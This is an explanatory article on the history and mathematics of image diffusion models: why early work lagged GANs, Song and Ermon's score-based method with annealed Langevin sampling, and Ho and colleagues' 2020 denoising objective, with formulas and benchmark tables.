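Early GANs and diffusion models nearly tied on MNIST, which is weak evidence that the two methods were not far apart at first. In their 2014 paper on GANs, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made "no claim" that their samples were better than those of existing methods. Later GANs were much better because many people improved them.

In November 2015, Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala published DCGAN, a set of design rules for convolutional GANs that made training more reliable. In 2018, Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced SNGAN, which made training more stable by limiting how much the second network's output could change in response to small changes in an image. Later that year, Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind trained BigGAN, with larger networks and much larger batches. At 128 by 128 pixels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in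 1,000 classes, it raised the best Inception score from 52.5 to 166.5 and lowered the FID from 18.6 to 7.4. In December 2018, Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia presented StyleGAN, which generated faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with an FID of 4.4.

Autoregressive models had the best likelihoods. On CIFAR-10, the best result fell from 3.00 bits per dimension for PixelRNN in 2016 to 2.80 for OpenAI's Sparse Transformer in 2019. Their image quality was much weaker. Gated PixelCNN, a 2016 relative of PixelRNN, scored 3.03 bits per dimension, but its images had about the same Inception score as those from infusion training.

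The scores below are for CIFAR-10. The figures for Gated PixelCNN, SNGAN and BigGAN are those that Ho and colleagues compiled in 2020.

| Model | Year | Class labels | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN of Salimans and colleagues | 2016 | None | 4.36 | – |
| GAN of Salimans and colleagues | 2016 | Some | 8.09 | – |
| Gated PixelCNN | 2016 | None | 4.60 | 65.9 |
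| Infusion training | 2017 | None | 4.62 | – |
| SNGAN | 2018 | None | 8.22 | 21.7 |
| BigGAN | 2018 | All | 9.22 | 14.7 |

The Inception score of GANs trained without labels nearly doubled in two years. The 2015 diffusion model is missing from the table because it predates both scores. In 2018, GANs produced the best pictures and autoregressive models had the best likelihood, so a researcher choosing a subject would have picked one of them over diffusion models.

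### Why diffusion models did not attract more people

Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting." Jiaming Song, who worked on GANs at Stanford before developing a faster way to sample from diffusion models in 2020, gave a fuller account in *Luma Labs' Diffusion Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He recalled that the 2015 method seemed slow and hard to understand, and that its experiments were very small, while GANs produced an image in one step and worked much better at large scale. He remembered the experiments as being on MNIST, though they went well beyond it, so the pictures may not have made much of an impression even on specialists.

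The best-supported reason is that diffusion models produced poor images. Ho told Quanta Magazine that to get the community's attention he "needed to make the model generate great-looking samples", and interest did pick up once he had them. But this explanation is partly circular, since the images stayed poor partly because so few people tried to improve them. GAN images were also poor in 2014, and became good through years of work by many groups. GANs may have attracted more people because early work on them visibly improved the images, and each improvement brought in more people.

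The lack of an agreed score for image quality is a weaker explanation. GAN researchers had no such score in 2015 either, and their field grew anyway. The lack of a score may have hurt diffusion models somewhat more, because slight improvements are hard to demonstrate without one when the images still look like coloured blobs.

Slow sampling can't be the whole explanation. Autoregressive models were also slow, yet researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere kept working on them because they had the best likelihoods available. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Jiaming Song recalled that people took up the 2020 diffusion model despite its slowness because it combined good images with stable training, which GANs lacked. The 2015 method had much the same stability, but without good images this gave researchers little reason to use it.

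Slow sampling did increase the amount of computing the research needed, though. Researchers usually compute an FID from 50,000 generated images. A GAN needs 50,000 passes through its network for that, and a diffusion model with 1,000 steps needs 50 million. The long CIFAR-10 run that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published used 85 million noisy examples. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computing as a single pass, so one such evaluation would have taken about a fifth as much as the whole training run. Researchers can judge early experiments from a few dozen images, but carefully comparing many variants would have taken a lot of computing. To this extent, slow sampling was a shortage of compute. It also influenced what people tried, as the two Montreal papers focused on cutting the number of steps.

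The physics vocabulary probably had a smaller effect. Sohl-Dickstein presented the work to physicists in 2015, at a workshop on nonequilibrium physics at the Yukawa Institute in Kyoto. The paper's title would not have helped someone searching for ways to estimate the gradient of a distribution, as Yang Song was in 2019. The vocabulary may have reduced the number of readers, but Huszar translated the idea into the language of VAEs within days, and the Montreal researchers understood it well enough to build on it.

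Competition from GANs is harder to separate from the quality of their images, because their popularity and image quality reinforced each other. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia recalled to Quanta Magazine that there was "so much excitement" about GANs. Yang Song, in a talk abstract that DataSig published, described their "long-time dominance" on many tasks. In a 2022 blog post, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote that GANs had largely ruled generative modelling and that diffusion was an entirely different paradigm. He also wrote that when many people work on a problem, they tend to find the same good ideas within a few months of each other, as happened with the text-to-image systems of 2022. The gap may therefore have lasted five years partly because so few people were working on diffusion.

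### The same results at Google Brain

Sohl-Dickstein, who had the most reason to improve diffusion models, had other work. According to his biography on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, he was a visiting scholar in Ganguli's lab and an academic resident at Khan Academy, an online education organisation, before he joined Google. In March 2017, when he was at Google Brain, the company's main deep learning group, he gave a talk on the method at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. His slides still presented the 2015 results. They showed the CIFAR-10 samples beside those of the 2014 GAN and of DRAW, a 2015 image generator, although GANs had improved considerably by then.

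The rest of the talk suggests his attention was on other topics. It covered a way of training models based on energy functions, a faster method of random sampling, and papers from 2016 and 2017 on the statistical physics of neural networks. His case for generative models was mainly scientific. He wanted to find structure in data such as medical scans and recordings of neurons, where labels are expensive or nobody knows which features matter. With those aims, he had less reason than a GAN researcher to spend years making pictures sharper. Discarded slides at the end list a "continuous time formulation" as future work, and he published one with Yang Song and others in late 2020.

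The slides from the talk show no larger training run, which is some evidence against the view that a lack of compute held the method back. The method's inventor was at Google Brain, which had far more computing power than a university laboratory. If the method had needed only a larger run, he was well placed to try one, and it would have been natural to include the better samples in the talk.

But it is only one case, and there are other possible explanations. An employee of a large company doesn't automatically get a large share of its machines, and failed experiments often go unreported. He may also never have tried, in which case the talk shows his priorities but not what more hardware would have done. If he did try, a larger version of the 2015 network might have made only slightly better blobs, which would suggest that the network or the objective was the obstacle.

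One well-equipped researcher's experience also doesn't show whether hardware prices kept students and small groups from trying the method, because that depends on what a run would have cost them in 2015.

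## A second route through score matching in 2019

The work that revived diffusion models began outside diffusion research. Yang Song and his adviser at Stanford, Stefano Ermon, wanted to generate images from an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of the data. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), they found that this worked only if they trained on images with many different noise levels and then removed the noise in stages.

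### The score and the normalising constant

For an image, the score is a list of numbers, one per colour value. Each number is how fast the image's log-probability rises as that value increases, so together they point towards more probable images. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the score at x is (m − x)/v, which points back to the mean and grows with distance from it.

The score avoids the normalising constant. If f(x) is the positive number that a network assigns to an image and Z is the total over all images, then p(x) = f(x)/Z, and

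∇ log p(x) = ∇ log f(x) − ∇ log Z = ∇ log f(x)

because Z is the same for every image and so has no gradient. A network can therefore output the score directly, and nothing has to add up to one.

Ordinary regression would need the true score of the data as a target, and nobody knows it. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proved that researchers can still minimise the expected squared distance between the model's score and the true one. The equivalent objective is the average over the data of

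½ ‖s(x)‖² + Σᵢ ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ

where s is the network's output. The sum has one derivative per colour value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which makes it too slow to compute for large networks and images.

### Learning the score by removing noise

Pascal Vincent found a much cheaper objective in 2011. Add Gaussian noise of a known strength σ to an image, so that x̃ = x₀ + σ·ε. The density q of the noisy images is then an average of Gaussians, each centred on one of the originals. The gradient of each Gaussian is the Gaussian itself multiplied by (x₀ − x̃)/σ². Dividing the gradient of q by q gives

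∇ log q(x̃) = average of (x₀ − x̃)/σ² over the originals that could have produced x̃

with each original weighted by its probability given x̃. A network trained with squared error learns exactly this kind of average. If its input is the noisy image and its target is (x₀ − x̃)/σ², it learns the score of the noisy data.

Suppose a pixel is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, σ is 0.3, and the noisy value is 0.7. There is a 90% chance that the original was 1, in which case the target is (1 − 0.7)/0.09, or about 3.3. Otherwise the original was 0 and the target is about −7.8. Both cases give the network the same input, so its best output is the weighted average, about 2.2, which is the exact score of the noisy data at 0.7.

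The best guess at the clean image is the noisy image x̃ plus σ² times the score of the noisy data, a result statisticians call Tweedie's formula. A network that removes noise well therefore also gives an estimate of that score, which is close to the score of the clean data only if σ is small.

### Why one noise level fails

Langevin dynamics, a sampling method from physics, turns a score into samples. It starts from any image and repeats

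x ← x + (α/2) · s(x) + √α · z

where α is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The score moves the image towards more probable ones, and the noise stops it from settling on the nearest peak. After enough sufficiently small steps, the image is a sample from the distribution.

This fails with photographs for several reasons. One is that photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. Song and Ermon could rebuild CIFAR-10 images with no visible difference from 2,165 numbers instead of 3,072. The density is zero outside that thin part, so the score doesn't exist there. When they trained a network on the unaltered images, the training loss fluctuated irregularly. Adding noise with σ = 0.01, which is almost invisible when pixel values run from 0 to 1, made the loss converge.

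Such weak noise still leaves most of the space empty. It moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55, while two training images are typically about 18 apart. The network gets no training examples from the gaps, so its output there is unreliable, and a sampler that starts from random pixels starts in a gap. Song and Ermon showed this in two dimensions, with a fifth of the data in one cluster and the rest in another. The network's estimates were accurate only near the clusters.

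Even with exact scores, Langevin dynamics produced the clusters in the two-dimensional example in the wrong proportions. In a well-separated cluster that holds a share π of the data, the log-density is log π + log p₁(x), where p₁ is the density within the cluster. Taking the gradient removes log π, so the score there does not depend on the cluster's share.

Song and Ermon trained their full network on real images with σ = 0.01 only and ran 1,000 steps of ordinary Langevin dynamics, but this didn't produce reasonable images. Matosevic, Hein and Nuzzo (2020), in *[Re] Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, repeated the test and found that the method failed even on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Stronger noise fills the gaps, but it makes the sampler produce noisy images.

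### Ten noise levels and their weights

Song and Ermon's solution used ten noise levels, from σ = 1 down to σ = 0.01, each about 0.6 times the one before. From strong noise, the network learns which way to move a sample that is far from the data, and from weak noise it learns the details. A single network learned all ten scores and received the noise level as an input. Dieleman points out that older denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to clean up corrupted data, usually handled only one noise level.

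The levels need weights because their targets differ greatly in size. Since x₀ − x̃ equals −σ·ε, the target is −ε/σ, and its square is typically 10,000 times larger at σ = 0.01 than at σ = 1. Without a correction, the weakest noise would dominate training. Song and Ermon multiplied the loss at each level by σ²:

σ² · ½ ‖s(x̃, σ) + ε/σ‖² = ½ ‖σ · s(x̃, σ) + ε‖²

The right-hand side is a squared error on the noise that weights every noise level equally. Ho and colleagues derived an objective of the same form from the variational bound in 2020. But the 2019 network had to output the score rather than the noise, so the typical size of its output varied a hundredfold between levels.

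### Annealed Langevin sampling

To generate an image, Song and Ermon started from random pixels and ran 100 Langevin steps at the strongest noise level. They used the result as the starting point for 100 steps at the next level, and continued down to the weakest. They called this annealed Langevin dynamics, after simulated annealing, an optimisation method that gradually lowers a temperature. The step size was proportional to σ²:

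| Level | σ | Noise on the 0–255 scale | Step size α | Random jump per step on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 255 | 0.2 | 114 |
| 4 | 0.215 | 55 | 0.0093 | 25 |
| 7 | 0.046 | 12 | 0.00043 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.00002 | 1 |

With these settings, α/2 is always 0.1·σ². By Tweedie's formula, each step therefore moves the image a tenth of the way towards the network's estimate of the clean image, then adds fresh noise at a little under half the current level. In the two-dimensional example, the annealed version produced the clusters in the right proportions.

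*Convergence for score-based generative modeling with polynomial complexity* (2022) proved error bounds for this sampler, and the proof covers noise levels that shrink by a constant factor, as Song and Ermon's do. The sampler was slow because each image took 1,000 passes through the network, as many as the 2015 diffusion model needed. Matosevic and colleagues needed 23 minutes to generate 1,000 images on a V100, a data-centre graphics card, so the 50,000 images for a full FID would take about 19 hours.

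### Results on CIFAR-10

Song and Ermon's model reached an Inception score of 8.87 on CIFAR-10, the best at the time for a model without class labels and well above the 4.62 of infusion training two years earlier. Its FID was 25.32, worse than SNGAN's 21.7. Song and Ermon took these scores from the best of 40 saved versions of the network, which they picked by calculating each version's FID on 1,000 images.

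The network was a RefineNet, a U-Net relative designed to label every pixel in a photograph. Song and Ermon trained it for 200,000 updates on batches of 128 images, using two Titan XP graphics cards. That makes 25.6 million noisy examples, less than a third of the 85 million in the long 2015 run. The better images therefore can't be due to more examples, although each example took more computing because the 2019 network was much deeper.

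Matosevic and colleagues could only partly reproduce the results. They rebuilt the model from the paper's description and checked the published code where the text was unclear. Their images looked good, but their Inception score of 6.5 and FID of 33.0 were worse than the paper's. They suspected that the cause was either small differences in the network or the instability of FID when computed from 1,000 images. The sampler was also sensitive to its settings. It produced mostly noise with 10 steps per noise level, and smooth images with little detail when they used 1,000.

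In an additional experiment, Song and Ermon replaced the RefineNet with a plainer network of about the same size that lacked the U-Net's direct links. It produced no meaningful images, even with all ten noise levels and the new objective. They had not tuned the training settings for this network, so a better-tuned version might have worked. Still, the result suggests that the 2019 objective was not enough without a suitable network.

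### The follow-up in June 2020

The 2019 method failed on images larger than 96 by 96 pixels, getting neither the structure nor the colours right. In *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020), Song and Ermon traced much of this failure to settings they had previously chosen by hand.

The strongest noise, with σ = 1, was too weak. It moves an image a long way in total, but only the part of that movement along the line between two images helps the sampler get from one to the other. Song and Ermon calculated that, for two images 18 apart, the score near one is almost unaffected by the other, whose average weight is below 10⁻¹⁷. They recommended setting the maximum σ to the largest distance between any two training images, about 50 for CIFAR-10. On the 2020 schedule of Ho and colleagues, σ = 1 corresponds to roughly step 400 of 1,000, and σ = 50 to roughly step 950.

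To isolate the effect of the starting noise level σ, Song and Ermon ran the sampler with exact scores for a mixture of 10,000 Gaussians centred on CIFAR-10 test images. The generated images were on average 10.1 apart when sampling started at σ = 1 and 18.7 apart when it started at σ = 50, compared with 17.8 for the real images.

The noise levels were also too far apart. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise of strength σ has a length of about 55σ, with a spread of only about 0.7σ. When the sampler moved from σ = 1 to σ = 0.6, the typical length dropped from 55 to 33, so the two levels had almost no noisy images in common. The follow-up used 232 levels for CIFAR-10, each about 4% weaker than the last, with five steps at each level. This raised the total number of steps from 1,000 to only 1,160.

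Song and Ermon also stopped giving the network the noise level σ as an input and instead divided its output by σ, so the network in effect predicted the noise with its sign reversed. They generated images using a running average of the network's weights from training, which removed the colour shifts seen in earlier images.

Their CIFAR-10 scores are hard to interpret because they depend on an extra denoising step at the very end, which makes no visible difference:

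| Model | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 model | 8.87 | 25.32 |
| 2019 model with final denoising | 7.32 | 29.8 |
| 2020 follow-up | 8.73 | 31.75 |
| 2020 follow-up with final denoising | 8.40 | 10.87 |

Song and Ermon added the final step after the first release, when Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues noticed its effect on FID. Without it, the follow-up has a worse FID than the 2019 model. Human judgements are more informative than FID here. In a test with faces at 64 by 64 pixels, people misjudged 20% of the real and generated images when the generated ones came from the 2019 model. The share rose to 37% with the follow-up, close to the 40% for ProgressiveGAN, a leading GAN from 2017.

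The follow-up produced convincing images at up to 256 by 256 pixels. Training took 22 hours on two V100s for CIFAR-10 and 41 hours on eight for the largest face images. The larger images took more hardware and deeper networks. But the CIFAR-10 network was nearly the same as in 2019, so the changes there came mostly from analysing the noise levels and the sampler.

### An independent arrival

After the 2019 paper appeared, Sohl-Dickstein emailed Song to point out that their models had "very strong connections", Song told Quanta Magazine. One connection is in the 2015 network's target, which was approximately 1.5·xₜ − ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ). The second term is Vincent's target for an image with that much noise, so the 2015 network was already learning the score plus a multiple of its own input.

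The revised text of the 2019 paper discusses the 2015 method, which seems to conflict with Song's recollection that he had not heard of diffusion models. The passage was probably added later, since the paper first appeared in July 2019 and Matosevic and colleagues mention additions to it on 29 October. In the passage, Song and Ermon call the 2015 method "not very scalable" because it has to simulate chains of thousands of steps during training. This overstates the computation required, because the formula for jumping straight to any noise level also applies to the 2015 forward process.

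The NeurIPS (2019) conference accepted *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* and published three reviews of it. None mentions the 2015 work either. One reviewer considered the ideas new and praised the model for matching GANs without "massive amounts of compute and data".

Most of the ingredients were several years old by then:

| Ingredient | Year |
|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 1983 |
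| Theory of Langevin sampling in discrete steps | 1996 |
| Score matching | 2005 |
| Denoising score matching | 2011 |
| Denoising autoencoders trained with gradually changing noise | 2014 |
| U-Net | 2015 |
| RefineNet, and the layer design that told the network the noise level | 2017 |
| One network for the scores at many noise levels, the σ² weighting and annealed Langevin sampling | 2019 |

The new parts were a training objective and a sampling procedure, each of which takes only a few lines of code. Both could have run on hardware available in 2015. Nvidia's Titan X, sold that year, had as much memory as the Titan XP and roughly half the speed, so the same training run would have taken about twice as long. Several of the network's components, however, came out after 2015.

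The idea seems to have been hard to find. Vincent missed it, and eight years passed between his result and the 2019 paper. According to one of the NeurIPS reviewers, Saeed Saremi and colleagues, including score matching's inventor, Hyvärinen, had tried to model the score directly and reported that their experiments failed. Song and Ermon's own model also failed with a single noise level, so using many levels may have made the difference.

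But once Song was working on score estimation, he found the step quickly. In May 2019 he and his co-authors released sliced score matching, a faster version of Hyvärinen's objective, and in July they released the image generator. In October, Zengyi Li, Yubei Chen and Friedrich Sommer released a paper that applied denoising score matching at several noise levels to a different kind of model. They may have been influenced by the July paper, so theirs is weaker evidence that researchers were arriving at the idea independently.

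Song reached the idea independently, which shows that it did not depend on the physics in the 2015 paper. He was a student, and he and his adviser found and tested it with two graphics cards. It is less clear whether they could have done so in 2015. They started from a network that already worked well for labelling pixels, and the only published attempt to do without its direct links failed. A U-Net from 2015 would have had those links, but nobody seems to have tested the 2019 objective on a network built only from parts available in 2015.

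## The denoising version of 2020 and how it is trained

Jonathan Ho had recently finished his doctorate at Berkeley when, according to Quanta Magazine, he realised that Yang Song's work could improve the 2015 diffusion model. Ho and his colleagues kept the forward process and the variational bound, and their paper repeats the 2015 derivation in an appendix "only for completeness". They changed what the network outputs, how much each noise level counts in training, and the network itself.

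### From the bound to a squared error on the noise

With its sign reversed, so that training lowers it, the bound is a sum:

L = L_T + Σ Lₜ₋₁ + L₀

L_T measures how far a fully noised image is from pure noise. Each middle term is the KL divergence between the correct denoising step and the model's step. L₀ is the model's negative log-likelihood for the exact pixel values, given the least noisy image.

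With the noise schedule fixed, the first term, L_T, has no trainable parameters, so training can ignore it. Under the 2020 schedule, L_T is about 0.00001 bits per dimension. Ho and colleagues chose a linear schedule over constant and quadratic ones. They used 1,000 steps to match the number of network passes in earlier work, and did not try other numbers of steps.

Fixing the variance of each reverse step at σₜ² turns the middle terms into squared distances between two means:

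Lₜ₋₁ = average of ‖μ̃ₜ − μ‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

The correct mean μ̃ₜ is a weighted sum of the original image x₀ and the noisy image xₜ. But the formula for jumping to any noise level can be rearranged to give x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ. Substituting this, and writing αₜ for 1 − βₜ, gives

μ̃ₜ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − (βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε ]

The network already receives xₜ, so the noise ε is the only unknown. Ho and colleagues gave the model's mean the same form, with the network's estimate ε̂ in place of ε. For the pixel that was at 0.089 after 250 steps, the factor in front of ε is 0.0073. A noise value of −0.5 therefore gives a mean of 1.0025 × (0.089 + 0.0037), or 0.093, which is also what the 2015 formula gives.

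When one mean is subtracted from the other, xₜ cancels and only the error in the noise remains:

Lₜ₋₁ = average of wₜ · ‖ε − ε̂‖² + constant, with wₜ = βₜ² / (2σₜ² αₜ (1 − ᾱₜ))

Once the schedule and the variances are fixed, raising the 2015 bound is exactly the same task as predicting the added noise, with a particular weight on the error at each step.

### Why this is also score matching

For noise of strength √(1 − ᾱₜ), the target in denoising score matching is −ε / √(1 − ᾱₜ). An estimate of the noise therefore doubles as an estimate of the score:

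s(xₜ, t) = −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

Each middle term of the bound is a denoising score matching loss at one noise level, as in Song and Ermon's 2019 objective. Ho and colleagues counted this equivalence among their main contributions.

The sampling procedures match as well. In terms of the score, and with σₜ² = βₜ, one reverse step is

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ + βₜ · s ] + √βₜ · z

where z is fresh noise. A Langevin step that adds the same amount of noise would move the image by only half as much, (βₜ/2) · s. In the diffusion model, half of the movement offsets the fresh noise and the other half takes the image to the next lower noise level. Song and Ermon chose their step sizes by hand, while here the schedule determines them.

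### The simple loss

If σₜ² is set to βₜ, the weight becomes βₜ / (2αₜ(1 − ᾱₜ)). Under the 2020 schedule it varies by a factor of 100:

| Step t | Strength of the noise on the 0–255 scale | Weight in the bound | Relative to step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 91 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.074 | 13 |
| 100 | 41 | 0.010 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 88 | 0.0053 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 122 | 0.0055 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 127 | 0.010 | 1.9 |

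The first steps have such large weights because the relative amount of noise changes fastest there. The variance of the noise grows nineteenfold between steps 1 and 10. The bound also measures lossless compression, which must reproduce the faintest speckle in a photograph as exactly as its subject.

Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and trained on

L_simple = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

with t drawn evenly from 1 to 1,000. For step 1 this involves a small approximation, since L₀ deals with whole-number pixel values. The first ten steps hold about 17% of the total weight in the bound and the first hundred about 37%. In the simple loss, their shares are 1% and 10%.

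At step 1 the noise is barely stronger than the gap between two neighbouring brightness levels, so removing it makes no visible difference. Ho and colleagues reasoned that giving such steps less weight focuses training on the harder task of removing strong noise, which requires inferring what the picture shows. Training on the bound gave better likelihoods, as expected, but the simple loss gave the best images.

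*Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (2022) distinguishes three ranges of noise. At the strongest noise levels, a model learns coarse features such as the overall colour scheme. At intermediate levels it learns the recognisable content, and at the weakest it learns a final clean-up that viewers can't perceive. The paper proposes giving the clean-up even less weight than the simple loss does.

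Equal weights also make the noise schedule more important. Kingma and Gao show that, in the limit of infinitely many steps, the bound depends only on the schedule's end points. The simple loss also depends on the schedule between them, because a noise level that takes up more steps gets more weight. The simple loss is therefore unsuitable for learning the schedule the way the 2015 model did. Training could lower the loss just by moving more steps to high noise levels, where the noise is easy to identify because the input contains little else.

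Dropping the weights also makes training less erratic. With 128 images in a batch, only about one batch in eight contains an example from step 1, and under the bound that example has some 90 times the weight of a typical one. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) measured the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the network) on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and found them much noisier for the bound than for an objective made up mostly of the simple loss. Sampling the steps with large terms more often, and correcting for the uneven sampling, removed much of the difference.

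The usual justification for the simple loss is that it favours what people can see. Shi and Titsias (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives*, give one that does not depend on human vision. They consider a hypothetical model that uses the network down to some noise level, then jumps to a clean image by drawing it from the exact distribution. They prove that the bound for such a model is better, on average, the earlier it makes this jump. The exact distribution is unknown, so nobody could generate images this way, but the exact part adds only a constant to the training objective. Adding up the bounds for many possible jump points gives a usable loss, in which the noisiest steps count most because they appear in every bound.

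This argument holds only if a step's weight, relative to its weight in the bound, never falls as the noise increases. Kingma and Gao use the same condition to prove that some reweighted losses equal the ordinary bound on images with added noise. The 2020 loss meets the condition only in part, because its relative weight rises a hundredfold from step 1 to about step 340, then halves by step 1,000. The theory therefore supports giving less weight to the faintest noise, but it doesn't show that equal weights are best.

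### Training and sampling step by step

To train the network, Ho and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. Pick an image x₀ from the training set.
2. Pick a step t at random from 1 to 1,000.
3. Draw Gaussian noise ε, with one value for each colour value in the image.
4. Compute the noisy image xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.
5. Give xₜ and t to the network, compare its output with ε, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error.

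Generating an image takes one pass through the network for each of the 1,000 steps:

1. Start with an image x₁₀₀₀ of pure Gaussian noise.
2. Give the current image and the step number to the network to get an estimate ε̂ of the noise.
3. Subtract βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) times ε̂ from the image, and divide the result by √αₜ.
4. Add fresh noise with standard deviation σₜ, except at the last step.
5. Repeat from the second instruction with the next lower step number, until step 1 is complete.

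The first reverse step shows how slowly the image changes. At step 1,000 the input is almost entirely noise, so a good estimate ε̂ is close to the input itself. The program subtracts 2% of the estimate from the input and divides the result by 0.99, which shrinks the pixel values to about 99% of what they were and leaves their variance at 0.98. Adding fresh noise with a variance of 0.02 brings the total back to one. The image is as noisy as before, but a small part of the noise is new, and the network's estimate has moved the rest very slightly towards a possible photograph.

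The last step adds no fresh noise because that noise would only leave visible grain. To compute likelihoods, Ho and colleagues treated the last step as a Gaussian and added up its probability over the interval for each of the 256 brightness levels. The bound is then the length of a lossless code for the original whole numbers, and the data don't need the random noise that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had to add to theirs.

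### The network

Ho and colleagues adapted the U-Net from PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model from 2017. The network uses four resolutions for CIFAR-10, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, and six for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each resolution has two residual blocks, which compute a correction with convolutions and add it to their input.

The network uses self-attention only at the 16 by 16 resolution, which has 256 positions and therefore about 65,000 pairs to compare. At 32 by 32, there would be 16 times as many pairs.

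Every residual block adds the embedding of the step number to its activations, so all parts of the network can adapt to the noise level, whereas in the 2015 model only the final stage could.

The CIFAR-10 network has 35.7 million parameters, and the one for larger images has 114 million. Ho and colleagues also trained a version with about 256 million parameters on photographs of bedrooms. They generated images with a running average of the network's weights, as Song and Ermon did in their 2020 follow-up. On CIFAR-10 they used dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the images were worse without it. They tuned most settings for image quality on CIFAR-10 and reused them for the larger images.

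### Why predicting noise needs a roomy network

A network could also predict the clean image instead of the noise, since either one can be calculated from the other once xₜ is known. Lai and colleagues describe the two choices as mathematically equivalent, but Ho and colleagues tried predicting the clean image early on and got worse samples.

According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the constant size of the noise target makes training numerically more stable, but predicting noise may need a larger model because noise fills the whole space of possible images, while photographs occupy only part of it.

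Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, call noise prediction "pivotal" to the success of the 2020 model, but show that it can fail completely in other networks. They trained Transformers that cut an image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of 768 numbers. In the following comparison the loss is always the squared error on the noise, and only the network's output differs:

| Images | Numbers in each patch | FID when the network outputs noise | FID when it outputs the clean image |
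|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 48 | 4.02 | 3.56 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 768 | 394.58 | 10.45 |

Both versions work with small patches, but the version that predicts noise produces nothing usable with large ones, because the noise in each patch uses up all the representation's capacity.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, calculated the error that a narrow layer causes in a network that predicts noise. Suppose the first layer reduces d input numbers to r. The noise in the d − r lost directions is independent of everything the later layers receive, so they cannot recover it. The squared error of the resulting clean image is then at least σ²(d − r), where σ is the strength of the noise relative to the image. If the network outputs the clean image directly instead, the best possible error stays bounded however strong the noise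 is.

The U-Net of 2020 didn't have this problem. According to Li and He, the early diffusion models for pixels typically expanded each pixel's three colour values into a much longer list of numbers, such as 128, in the first layer, and had direct links that carried fine detail to the output. The advantage of noise prediction therefore depended partly on the convolutional networks available in 2020. A researcher who had tried it in 2015 with a narrow network might have seen little benefit.

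### Image quality and likelihood

On CIFAR-10, the model trained with the simple loss reached an FID of 3.17 and an Inception score of 9.46. Song and Ermon's 2019 model had an FID of 25.32. The closest competitor among models without class labels was a version of StyleGAN2, Nvidia's successor to StyleGAN, adapted to small datasets and released in June 2020. It had a slightly worse FID of 3.26 but a better Inception score of 9.74. With class labels, the same GAN reached an FID of 2.67.

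The FID of 3.17 compares generated images with the training set, which is standard practice. The FID against the test set was 5.24. Ho and colleagues trained each final model once and reported the lowest (best) FID reached during training, so 3.17 is probably a little too low. But Nichol and Dhariwal got 3.29 with the same objective, schedule and number of steps, so the result holds up well.

The comparison with GANs was less favourable for larger photographs. The table below gives FIDs for LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject, at 256 by 256 pixels:

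| Model | Bedrooms | Churches | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressiveGAN | 8.34 | 6.42 | 37.52 |
| StyleGAN | 2.65 | 4.21 | 8.53 |
| StyleGAN2 | – | 3.86 | 6.93 |
| Diffusion model, 114 million parameters | 6.36 | 7.89 | 19.75 |
| Diffusion model, about 256 million parameters | 4.90 | – | – |

The diffusion model beat ProgressiveGAN on bedrooms and cats but not on churches, and it was well behind StyleGAN on all three. Quanta Magazine writes that the 2020 models matched or surpassed all competitors on one benchmark of image quality, which is roughly true of the FID on CIFAR-10 but not of the LSUN results. In 2020, diffusion models caught up with the best GANs on small images, but on large images only with GANs from about three years earlier.

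The diffusion model that produced the best images had a likelihood score of 3.75 bits per dimension, worse than the 2.80 reached by the best autoregressive model, the Sparse Transformer. The diffusion model's scores on training and test images differed by only 0.03, so it wasn't memorising its training images.

### Where the bits go

To explain how such good images could come with such a mediocre likelihood, Ho and colleagues treated the model as a compression scheme. The sender transmits the image in stages, from the noisiest version to the cleanest. The receiver has the same model, so each stage only costs as many bits as the correct denoising step differs from the one that the model expects. After any stage, the receiver can estimate the finished image by removing the predicted noise. No practical program can carry out this scheme for whole images, but the model gives its cost in bits.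 For a CIFAR-10 image, the costs convert to bytes as follows:

| Reverse steps completed | Bits per dimension so far | Bytes per image | Typical error on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.007 | 3 | 38 |
| 700 | 0.029 | 11 | 24 |
| 900 | 0.120 | 46 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 682 | 0.95 |
| Exact pixel values | 3.75 | 1,440 | 0 |

The last row adds L₀, which makes up 1.97 of the 3.75 bits. These bits correct errors that are typically smaller than one brightness level, which nobody can see. This is the basis for the finding that more than half of the code describes invisible detail.

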